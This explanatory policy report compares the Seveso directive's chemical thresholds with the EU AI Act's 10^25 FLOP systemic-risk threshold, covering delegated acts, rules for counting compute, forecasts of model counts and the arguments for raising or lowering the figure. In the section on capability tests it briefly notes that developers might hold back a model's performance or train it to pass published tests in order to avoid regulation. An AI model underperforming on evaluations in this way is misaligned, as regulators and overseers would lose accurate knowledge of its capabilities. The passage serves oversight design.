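Tetraphosphorus trisulphide loses its thresholds because the 23rd ATP changes its classification, and nobody had to show that it could not cause a major accident. But to remove a substance that keeps its classification, the Commission would need an assessment under Article 4, a legislative proposal, and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council.

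Parliament and the Council can object to an ATP that the Commission adopts as a delegated act, but they cannot amend it. To keep paint factories out of Seveso's upper tier when isophorone diisocyanate moves to category 1, they would have to reject the whole 23rd ATP, including its 31 other entries. Workers and customers would then lose the new warnings on all those chemicals, even though the problem exists only in Seveso.

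This arrangement is reasonable. Legislators decide how many tonnes of a category 1 poison bring a site under Seveso, while scientists and the Commission decide which poisons belong in category 1. If Parliament had to approve each classification for Seveso, the list would soon be out of date, and companies could lobby over every entry. The automatic reference also limits the Commission, which has to follow the evidence on a substance's hazards and cannot add it to Seveso simply to cover more sites.

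The committee's argument about economic effects is harder to reconcile with the adopted directive. It wanted a full legislative procedure for adding substances because a single addition could affect many companies. Reclassifying a widely used chemical can affect just as many, yet legislators accepted that this would change the directive's coverage automatically. The Commission's proposal would have allowed a correction about as quickly as the reclassification that caused the problem, but under the adopted directive corrections take longer.

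### Great Britain since Brexit

Great Britain no longer follows new ATPs. Its COMAH regulations still use Seveso III's categories and thresholds, but since the end of 2020 the binding classifications have come from the GB mandatory classification and labelling list. HSE maintains the list, considers proposals for new entries and the opinions of ECHA's committee, and makes recommendations to ministers. The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions decides, with the consent of the Scottish and Welsh governments. Northern Ireland continues to apply the EU's version of CLP.

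The two lists can therefore diverge when one side reclassifies a substance and the other does so later or not at all. Isophorone diisocyanate will move to category 1 in the EU in February 2027, but it will move in Great Britain only if ministers make the same change. From then until they do, a paint factory in Ireland with 30 tonnes would be in the upper tier, while the law would not cover an identical factory in Wales, assuming that both suppliers use the category on the official list.

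Unlike the Commission, British ministers could also accept a chemical's new classification and raise its COMAH threshold at the same time, because the COMAH thresholds are in secondary legislation, which ministers can amend by making new regulations. They could do this if HSE found that a chemical deserved a stricter label but posed little danger in storage. HSE is well placed to advise on both decisions because it also helps enforce COMAH and so has access to the records of the sites affected.

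## The EU AI Act: the Commission's power to move the 10^25 line

Parliament and the Council refused to let the Commission add substances to Seveso's Annex I, but Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act. The Commission can also affect which models reach the threshold without changing it, because its guidelines explain how to count training compute, which the Act does not do in detail.

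### The wording of Article 51(3)

Under the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds, which is the wording of a duty. Article 52 grants a related power with the weaker phrase "is empowered to adopt". In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission describes itself as "empowered" to adjust the thresholds, which understates the duty.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold only "when necessary", and sets no deadline, review interval or test of necessity. By contrast, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on overlapping product rules. A critic of the 10^25 threshold could accuse the Commission of neglecting its duty, but would have to prove that a change was necessary, a technical judgement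 that courts usually leave to the Commission. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026.

Article 51(3) lists two possible reasons for a change, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, and the words "such as" leave room for others. The two listed reasons can support opposite changes to the threshold. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 10^25, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. More efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP. The threshold then covers models further behind the leaders, which is an argument for raising it.

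Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the purpose of the change, which is for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art". The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects the required level to rise as those models improve. On that reading, a training method that helps every developer equally does not justify lowering the threshold, because the leading models improve too. Lowering it would make sense if some developers caught up with the leaders using much less compute. The definition therefore favours raising the threshold over time. The weakness of this approach is that a model that can help with a serious cyberattack does not become safer when a rival releases a better one.

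Article 51(3) also refers to thresholds in both of the paragraphs before it, although only the second contains a number. Under the first, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission could perhaps use a delegated act to specify which test results count as high-impact. Recital 111, part of the Act's introductory text, supports this reading. It calls the compute figure an "initial threshold" that needs to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks and indicators of capability. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

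### The procedure in Article 97

*Article 97 exercise of the delegation* requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before adopting a delegated act. After adopting the act, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council, and either can block it within three months or extend that period by another three. The period ends early if both tell the Commission that they will not object. If the Commission adopted a new threshold and notified both institutions on 15 January 2027, then without early clearance the threshold would take effect in mid-April at the earliest, or mid-July if either institution extended the period.

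The delegation lasts five years and renews itself for further five-year periods.

| Step | Rule | Date in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation starts | Fixed in the Act | 1 August 2024 |
| Commission reports on its use of the power | At least nine months before the end | End of October 2028 |
| Last chance for Parliament or the Council to oppose renewal | Three months before the end | End of April 2029 |
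| First period ends | Five years after the start | End of July 2029 |

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published or on a later date, and does not undo delegated acts already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and the Council did not object in time but revoked the power a year later, the threshold would stay at 10^26, and restoring the old figure would take new legislation.

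The European Parliament and Council can also change the 10^25 threshold themselves through the ordinary legislative procedure. When they amended more than thirty articles of the AI Act in the 2026 Digital Omnibus, they renewed the wording of the delegation but left Article 51 unchanged.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission can place an individual model in the systemic-risk class using the criteria in Annex XIII. It says these include the model's number of users, its scalability, its access to tools and evaluations of its capabilities. Compute is a poor guide to a model's autonomy or tool use, but the Commission says either can be decisive for models that run AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

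*Article 52* of the AI Act gives the Commission a second power, to adopt delegated acts "specifying and updating" these criteria through the same procedure. This wording clearly allows the Commission to define autonomy more precisely, for example, and "updating" probably allows it to add a new criterion.

Changing Annex XIII affects coverage less directly than changing the threshold. A lower threshold would apply to every model above it on the day it took effect. New criteria would only widen the range of models that the Commission may designate, and each model would stay out of the class until the Commission designated it. The Commission would control how many models it added this way, but would have to justify each designation.

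### How far a delegated act could go

Delegated acts cannot change the essential parts of a law, so Parliament and the Council treated the threshold's exact figure as non-essential when they gave the Commission power over it.

The Commission can lower the threshold, since the power to "amend" it works in both directions and algorithmic improvement is one of the listed grounds. But a court could find that an extreme figure, such as 10^23 or 10^30 FLOP, changed something essential in the Act. A threshold of 10^23 would match the Commission's own rough test for a general-purpose model, so nearly every such model would be presumed to carry systemic risk and the Act's distinction between two classes would largely disappear. At 10^30, the systemic-risk class would contain only models that the Commission designated or found to have high-impact capabilities by other means.

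Replacing compute with another measure is harder to justify. The Act bases the presumption on cumulative computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and lets the Commission amend the threshold and "supplement" benchmarks and indicators. The Commission could therefore add a second presumption based on a test score, so that a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would enter the class if it scored high enough. Replacing the compute test with scores would go beyond supplementing. A rule requiring both 10^25 FLOP and a minimum score is a closer case. The Commission could defend it as an amended threshold, although it would exclude models that legislators had expected to cover.

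A relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute used for the largest known model, would suit the Act's comparison with the most advanced models but would be difficult to apply. Developers often keep their compute secret, and a company planning a training run could not know where the threshold would be when the run finished. Parliament and the Council would also lose their chance to object to each change if the threshold moved automatically with every large release. The Commission could avoid most of these problems by using a ratio internally and publishing the result as a fixed number in a new delegated act every year or two.

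The Commission's guidelines already contain a relative threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original's compute and the original is in the systemic-risk class, the cutoff is instead a third of the Article 51 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

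Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 6 × 10^25 to train. This is less than a third of the original compute (2 × 10^25), so the company is not a provider. If the developer has not disclosed the original compute and the company cannot estimate it, the substitute figure of a third of the Article 51 threshold applies, and the company takes on the duties for models with systemic risk. A delegated act that raised the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would raise the substitute to 10^25 and free the company from those duties, without any change to the rule on modifications.

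### What counts as training compute

Recital 111 counts the computation that a developer uses to make a model more capable "prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and fine-tuning is later training on selected material. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

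| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merged into the new one or used as its starting point | Training a parent model used in distillation |
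| Later training by the same provider, even after release | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Research experiments that only teach the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

If a developer starts a new model from an old model's parameters, the compute used to train the old model counts toward the 10^25 line. It does not count if the new model only learns from the old one's outputs, although the developer still benefits from that training. The compute used to generate those outputs counts if the data are private.

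The guidelines also define training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 FLOP test, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, providers count only computation that directly updates the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count the cumulative total. The compute spent generating synthetic data can therefore put a model in the stricter class, but it cannot make the model general-purpose.

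Providers and the European Commission could disagree about whether training after release counts towards the threshold. The Commission regards everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle, and expects providers to monitor their compute throughout. Under this approach, a model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its provider used another 10^24 FLOP to improve it the following year. But the recital refers to computation "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that work after release does not count. The Commission could reply that each improved version is a new deployment, though that is hard to reconcile with its view that all the versions are a single model.

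Estimates add more uncertainty. For 10,000 chips that run for 30 days at 40% of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the calculation is:

10,000 × 2,592,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

At 38% of peak speed, the result is 9.7 × 10^24, which puts the model 3% below the threshold. The permitted margin of error is 30%, so two careful providers with identical models could end up in different classes.

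### One model under three counting rules

A hypothetical developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning adds 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 9.0 × 10^24.

One trillion of the tokens are synthetic. To get them, the developer had an earlier model of the same size generate 4 trillion tokens and kept the best quarter. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes, because the model does not have to update itself. The cost of all 4 trillion was therefore:

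2 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

| Rule for synthetic data | Amount added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything generated (current rule for private data) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Count only the tokens kept | 0.4 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Count nothing (current rule for publicly accessible data) | 0 | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |

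Every row describes the same model. If the Commission stopped counting discarded samples, the developer would leave the class without a delegated act or any change to 10^25. As the guidelines are worded, the developer could also leave it by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public material, but that reason hardly applies to a developer that generated the data itself.

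The 30% margin might not help a developer that has calculated 1.06 × 10^25. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training ends, so this developer would struggle to defend reporting a lower figure as its best judgement.

### Guidelines and delegated acts compared

| | Delegated act | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission can change | The threshold, and added benchmarks and indicators | How it interprets and counts training compute |
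| Consultation | Experts from every member state | The European AI Board, which represents member states |
| Veto for Parliament or the Council | Yes | No |
| Binding on providers | Yes | No |

The requirement to involve the Board comes from the Digital Omnibus version of the Act. The Commission had already presented its draft to the Board in June 2025, after a month-long public consultation.

That process also produced the largest change to a compute threshold so far. The consultation draft set the test for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final version set it at 10^23. The consultation opened on 22 April and the Commission published the guidelines on 18 July, so the tenfold change took less time than the standard objection period for a delegated act. All eight of the Commission's reference models would have been above the draft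 figure. One of them, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, is below the final figure, although it has more parameters than any of the others whose size the Commission gives.

The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, but has not set a date.

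Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. The invented developer could ignore the guidelines, leave out its discarded samples and defend that choice if the Commission fined it. That would be a considerable risk, since the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The exclusion for public data has less support in the recital, which makes no such distinction. But a provider has no reason to challenge a rule that keeps its model out of the class, so counting rules that are too strict are more likely to reach the court than rules that are too lenient.

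The guidelines are a sensible place for technical detail, because training methods change faster than legislation and nobody could write a complete list of what to count. But a counting rule can matter as much as the threshold itself. Excluding discarded samples would put the hypothetical developer below the threshold, just as raising it from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25 would, but only raising it would require a delegated act that Parliament could veto.

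### Deadlines for providers

The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can start before training begins. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

A provider that contests the classification has to show that its model falls short of the most advanced models, for example with benchmark results or forecasts, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason, because it considers that the risk remains and the provider still has to manage it.

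| Event | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|
| Model meets the threshold, or the provider learns that it will | Two weeks to notify |
| Provider contests the classification | Duties continue during the assessment |
| Commission accepts the arguments | Duties end when the provider is informed |
| Commission rejects them | Duties apply from the moment the model met the condition |
| Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | Duties start when the provider is informed; it can request reassessment after six months |
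| Provider released the model before 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their market access (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The extra time for older models covers their whole lifecycle, so a company that keeps improving a model it released in June 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. A company that started a new pre-training run in September 2025 had to comply from the outset. The Commission does not require providers of older models to retrain them where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

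### If the threshold itself changes

The AI Act has no transition rule for models that become covered, or stop being covered, when the threshold changes. The two-year compliance period applies only to models released before 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus did not extend it, although the European Parliament and Council wrote other grace periods into that law. For instance, companies whose generative AI systems were already on the market got four extra months to start marking their output as artificial.

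If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP from 1 March 2028, a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and released in 2026 would meet the condition that day, and its provider would have until 15 March to notify the Commission. The two weeks could start earlier, once the provider knew the change was certain. The duties to assess risks and protect the model against cyberattack would apply from 1 March. A Seveso operator in the same position gets a year to notify and two years to write a safety report.

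The Commission could soften this by adopting the delegated act well before it applies, as it does with new chemical classifications. It could also try to apply the lower number only to models whose training starts afterwards. This second option would be less secure legally, because Article 51(3) covers thresholds and benchmarks, and legislators set the Act's transition periods themselves.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25 floating-point operations, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It could still belong to the class of models with systemic risk, because the Act defines that class by capabilities and treats compute only as evidence of them. The Commission would have to update its published list of these models, but the Act does not specify whether the provider's duties would end automatically or only after a decision.

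Models that the Commission had designated under Annex XIII would stay in the class even if it raised the threshold. Their providers could ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after designation, and only if they had new reasons. A higher threshold might be one, since it would be evidence that the state of the art had advanced.

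## Pressure to raise the EU compute threshold, 2025 to 2026

France asked the Commission to revise the 10^25 FLOP threshold in January 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models applied. Germany and several experts later also called for a change. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, but by late November there was no sign of a new threshold.

### From France's request to enforcement

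In a paper dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, along with the criteria and indicators for systemic risk, by 2 August 2025, when the duties would start (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The paper was France's contribution to a package for simplifying EU law, and it also asked for a pause in new legislation. A delegated act suited both aims because it could change the threshold without reopening the AI Act.

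*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July 2025 France and Germany were both pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, had a direct interest in the change, since its Large 2 model is listed among those above 10^25 FLOP in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025).

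The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update at the European AI Board's meeting on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

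An internal Commission note from early February 2026 ranked the secondary legislation planned under the Act. Procedural rules for enforcement came first, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The compute threshold review was also a priority, but the criteria for systemic risk ranked lower, and it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. France had asked for both the review and the criteria.

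In April the Commission had still not committed to changing the compute threshold, and a review can end without a change. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, did not change the compute threshold. The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but it has no such timetable for the threshold.

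Before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission said it preferred to check compliance through technical discussions with providers, and might use its formal powers if those were not enough. Its account mentions neither a new threshold nor the designation of any model. The AI Board met again on 18 November. The summary of that meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers a review of technological developments but no change to the threshold.

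The 10^25 threshold therefore appears to have still applied at the start of December 2026. A delegated act changing it would normally have been under review by Parliament and the Council for at least three months, so a change is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Designations are harder to rule out, because each takes effect as soon as the Commission informs the provider.

By then, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, Uuk reports, and campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament had written to EU leaders to demand full enforcement. This pressure also made any loosening of the rules harder to defend, even though a higher threshold might not have helped the companies involved in those incidents, since their newest models could well be above it.

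### How many models are above the threshold

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Where it can, the research institute Epoch AI calculates compute from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. For other models, it infers compute from benchmark scores. The leading image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so it judges those by user preferences and the developer's computing resources.

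The counts in the table come from Epoch AI's data, and most of them appear in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The zeros follow from Epoch AI's finding that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |

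The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP grew sixfold in 2024, and developers added six more in about two months of early 2025. A separate, undated list from Epoch AI has 33 publicly disclosed models. At least six developers had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI.

The AI Act could cover fewer or more models than these counts include. Kumar and Manning note that the Act does not apply to models that developers offer only outside the EU, and that in April 2025 it was unclear whether image and video generators counted as general-purpose. But a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself, and the counts leave out such modified versions.

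### Who would leave at 10^26

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 would have put about 28 of the 30 models below it. They included OpenAI's GPT-4o (about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), Google's Gemini Ultra (5 × 10^25) and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (about 4 × 10^25), as well as OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2. Raising a threshold can only remove models, so the net loss would have equalled the gross change. By contrast, when Seveso changed its toxicity categories, some sites entered the directive's scope while others left it.

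For the companies with the largest models, raising the threshold would mainly remove duties for older models, because their newer ones would still exceed it. Companies whose largest model was between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer have any model above the threshold, so France and Germany would help them most by raising it.

That relief might not last long. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months. A European company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and increases its compute 4.5-fold each year would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 13 months.

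The timing of a change also affects how much it saves. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 before then, it could spare the providers of all 28 models the stricter duties. The exceptions would be any models that the Commission designated individually or found to have high-impact capabilities by other means.

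### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models in three steps. They first projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure combines growth of 6.3-fold a year in the training compute recorded by Epoch AI with an outside forecast of 3.4-fold, to which they gave three times as much weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

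They then assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models for users, research experiments and other uses.

Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. They assumed that each year's largest model uses between 5% and 50% of the total, and they made smaller shares more likely because they expected more companies to train models at that scale. Models within a factor of ten of the largest use about 90% of the compute, the next tenfold band uses about 9%, and so on. The simulation fills each band with randomly sized models until they use up its compute. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times, varying the uncertain quantities.

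A simplified example uses a year in which developers spend 10^27 FLOP on training, 20% of it on the largest model. That model uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the top band runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 and contains 9 × 10^26 FLOP of training. If the average model in the band uses 6 × 10^25, the number of models is:

(9 × 10^26) / (6 × 10^25) = 15

The table gives median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The fixed-threshold columns cover all models released by the end of the year, while the last column covers only that year's new models.

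| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

Based on the median projections, raising the threshold to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would exclude 53 of 77 models (69%). The same change at the end of 2028 would exclude 84 of 165 (51%). Epoch AI similarly projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. About 30 models were above 10^25 in April 2025, so by that projection, a tenfold increase at the start of 2027 would return the number of covered models to roughly its April 2025 level.

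The observed counts for each year from 2020 to 2023 fell within the forecast's 90% intervals. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test was not independent. The forecast also estimated that 23 AI models would be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the actual 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model from real data.

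The medians are probably too low. Epoch AI's main database includes only notable models, such as those with many users, high costs or record results, so it misses some ordinary ones. This omission matters little for models near the frontier, but a model trained with 10^25 FLOP will be far from it by 2028. Kumar and Manning's intervals do not directly account for the missing models.

The last column stays at 14 to 16 new models a year partly because of the assumptions. If total compute and the largest model both grow tenfold, the calculation above still gives 15, because every quantity in it grows by the same factor. A relative threshold would cover many more models if several companies caught up with the leader, and fewer if one company moved far ahead.

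Kumar and Manning describe how a regulator could apply such a threshold. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would identify the largest existing model and cover any new model at least a tenth as large. This would keep the number of newly covered models manageable. However, the published figure would be fixed for only three months, and training runs typically take two to six months.

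### The argument for a higher threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for raising the threshold to 10^26. It is an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. It argues that compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that a threshold of 10^25 covers too many, including older models that probably do not pose systemic risks.

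Their main practical concern is the regulator's capacity. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Each employee would have about two models to follow if Kumar and Manning's median estimate of 77 models at the end of 2026 is correct. If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the unit would have more staff than models.

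That comparison overstates the workload, because many of the 77 models are old and a single company may submit similar documents for several. The Commission could also hire more people. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union called for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to have adequate money and staff, including enough permanent technical experts. Kumar and Manning also raise the possibility of making the duties lighter for less risky models while keeping them covered. The burden on smaller companies is therefore a reason to review the duties as well as the threshold.

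Forecasts of the workload also vary widely. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. The upper end of Kumar and Manning's interval for December 2026 is 119. The highest figures are a poor basis for choosing a particular threshold, though the case for some increase does not depend on them.

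Raising the threshold once, to 10^26, would not keep the number of covered models between 10 and 20 for long. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 24 models at the end of 2026 and 47 a year later. By the end of 2027, the threshold would have to be around 10^27 to cover only ten models.

Erben and colleagues recognise that the threshold will need repeated changes and propose reviewing it twice a year. They note that a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for compute roughly doubling in that time. They also want regulators to publish likely future ranges so that developers can plan. The AI Act's procedure is slow for twice-yearly changes, because Parliament and the Council can take six months to consider each delegated act. The Commission could instead announce several future increases in one act, but it would have to guess how fast compute will grow.

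Raising the threshold automatically in line with the compute used to train the largest model would avoid repeated decisions, but Erben and colleagues see drawbacks. Developers could not be sure which duties would apply when they finished training, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose its compute. An automatic rule might also miss a smaller model that became highly capable through better methods.

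### Efficiency and the argument for keeping 10^25

One argument for keeping the threshold is that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time as developers find better training data, model designs and techniques. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can be considerably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the earlier model was powerful enough to need a risk assessment, it is hard to explain why the later one should be exempt.

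One argument for raising the threshold is that the AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones of their time. Erben and colleagues note that better training methods also help the leading developers, who mostly use the savings to train larger models. Models trained with 10^25 FLOP can therefore improve every year and still fall further behind. They also argue that a once-dangerous capability may become less dangerous as society adapts, for example by using other AI models to defend against attacks.

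The two sides want the threshold to do different things. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, while the leading models' compute grows 4.5-fold. After two years, a threshold that starts at 10^25 would have to become:

- 10^25 / 2² = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, to keep covering the same capability
- 10^25 × 4.5² ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP, to stay the same distance behind the leaders' compute.

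The second figure is about 80 times the first. Keeping 10^25 meets neither aim exactly, because the models just above the threshold become more capable each year, while some models with the original capability fall below it. Keeping it does help companies somewhat in planning training runs and budgets, since they know the number in advance.

The annual halving is only an assumption, and efficiency gains are hard to measure. To isolate the effect of one method, researchers have to train otherwise similar models with and without it, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Erben and colleagues judge that compute has grown faster than efficiency, but they stress that this is uncertain and suggest that regulators fund such experiments. They also warn that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a steady past trend may be a poor guide to future gains.

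The case for raising the threshold also depends on how far new methods spread. If the leading developers' methods reach other companies, models near 10^25 FLOP will become more capable, which strengthens the case for keeping them covered. If the leaders don't share their methods, other companies will fall further behind, which favours a higher threshold under the Act's definition.

### The argument for lowering the threshold

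Lowering the threshold is the logical response if it is meant to represent a constant level of capability. It would also reduce the advantage of companies with especially efficient training methods, which can build powerful models without reaching the current threshold.

Lowering the threshold steeply increases the number of models it covers. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data had 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. A lower threshold would cover the efficient new models that regulators wanted to reach, but also many old ones that were trained before better methods existed and are therefore less capable than their compute now suggests.

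A cut-off date could exempt the older models, but Erben and colleagues consider that a significant complication. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, after trying other tools. One such tool is the Commission's power under the Act to designate individual models below the threshold. The Commission can use it to cover an efficient new model without covering every older model of the same size, if it learns of the new model in time.

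Lowering the threshold would also do little about capabilities that developers add after pre-training with little extra compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training that improved its reasoning, according to Erben and colleagues. If companies increasingly reuse a base model and improve it with small amounts of compute, total compute will barely rise while capabilities change a great deal. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP might be more dangerous than another trained with 8 × 10^24, but any compute threshold low enough to cover the first would also cover the second.

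### Adding tests of capability

The remaining option is to judge capability more directly. France's request was partly of this kind, since it covered criteria and indicators as well as compute. In February 2025, LexisNexis noted that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were weakening the link between compute and capability. It discussed qualitative criteria as an alternative.

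Erben and colleagues report that compute helps to predict average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for individual ones. This is an important weakness because systemic risk can depend on a single ability, such as finding flaws in other people's software. Testing that ability would provide more information about the risk than a more precise compute estimate would.

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas a test needs a trained model. By then the company has spent most of the money and may be close to release. Developers could also train a model to do well on a published test, or hold back its performance to avoid regulation. Erben and colleagues therefore regard compute as the best available first filter, despite its faults.

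It would be better for the Commission to both raise the compute threshold and designate smaller models that perform unusually well than to do only one. Older and weaker models would then leave the class, while efficient new ones would stay in it. This depends on someone testing models below the threshold, which would take up some of the staff time that a higher threshold would save. It also makes the Commission's priorities for 2026 awkward, because the Commission favours reviewing the compute figure but has put off work on the designation criteria that would make a higher figure safer. It can already designate models under the existing criteria, but clearer ones would help providers predict its decisions.

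The work could build on the Joint Research Centre's collection, which includes studies on identifying high-impact capabilities and on how many people a model reaches, as well as the study by Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing benchmark results with reported compute and investigating any model that does much better than its compute would predict. They propose this to catch companies that understate their compute, but it could also identify models with unusually efficient training, which a compute threshold is most likely to miss.

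Checks on what providers report would be useful wherever the threshold ends up. The open letter that Uuk describes warns that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Erben and colleagues propose that providers estimate their compute in two ways, from the model's size and data and from the hardware they used. When outsiders have to guess some of the figures, the two estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a model estimated at 7 × 10^25 FLOP by one method could be estimated at 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP by the other.

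## United States export controls: replacing the unit in which computers are measured

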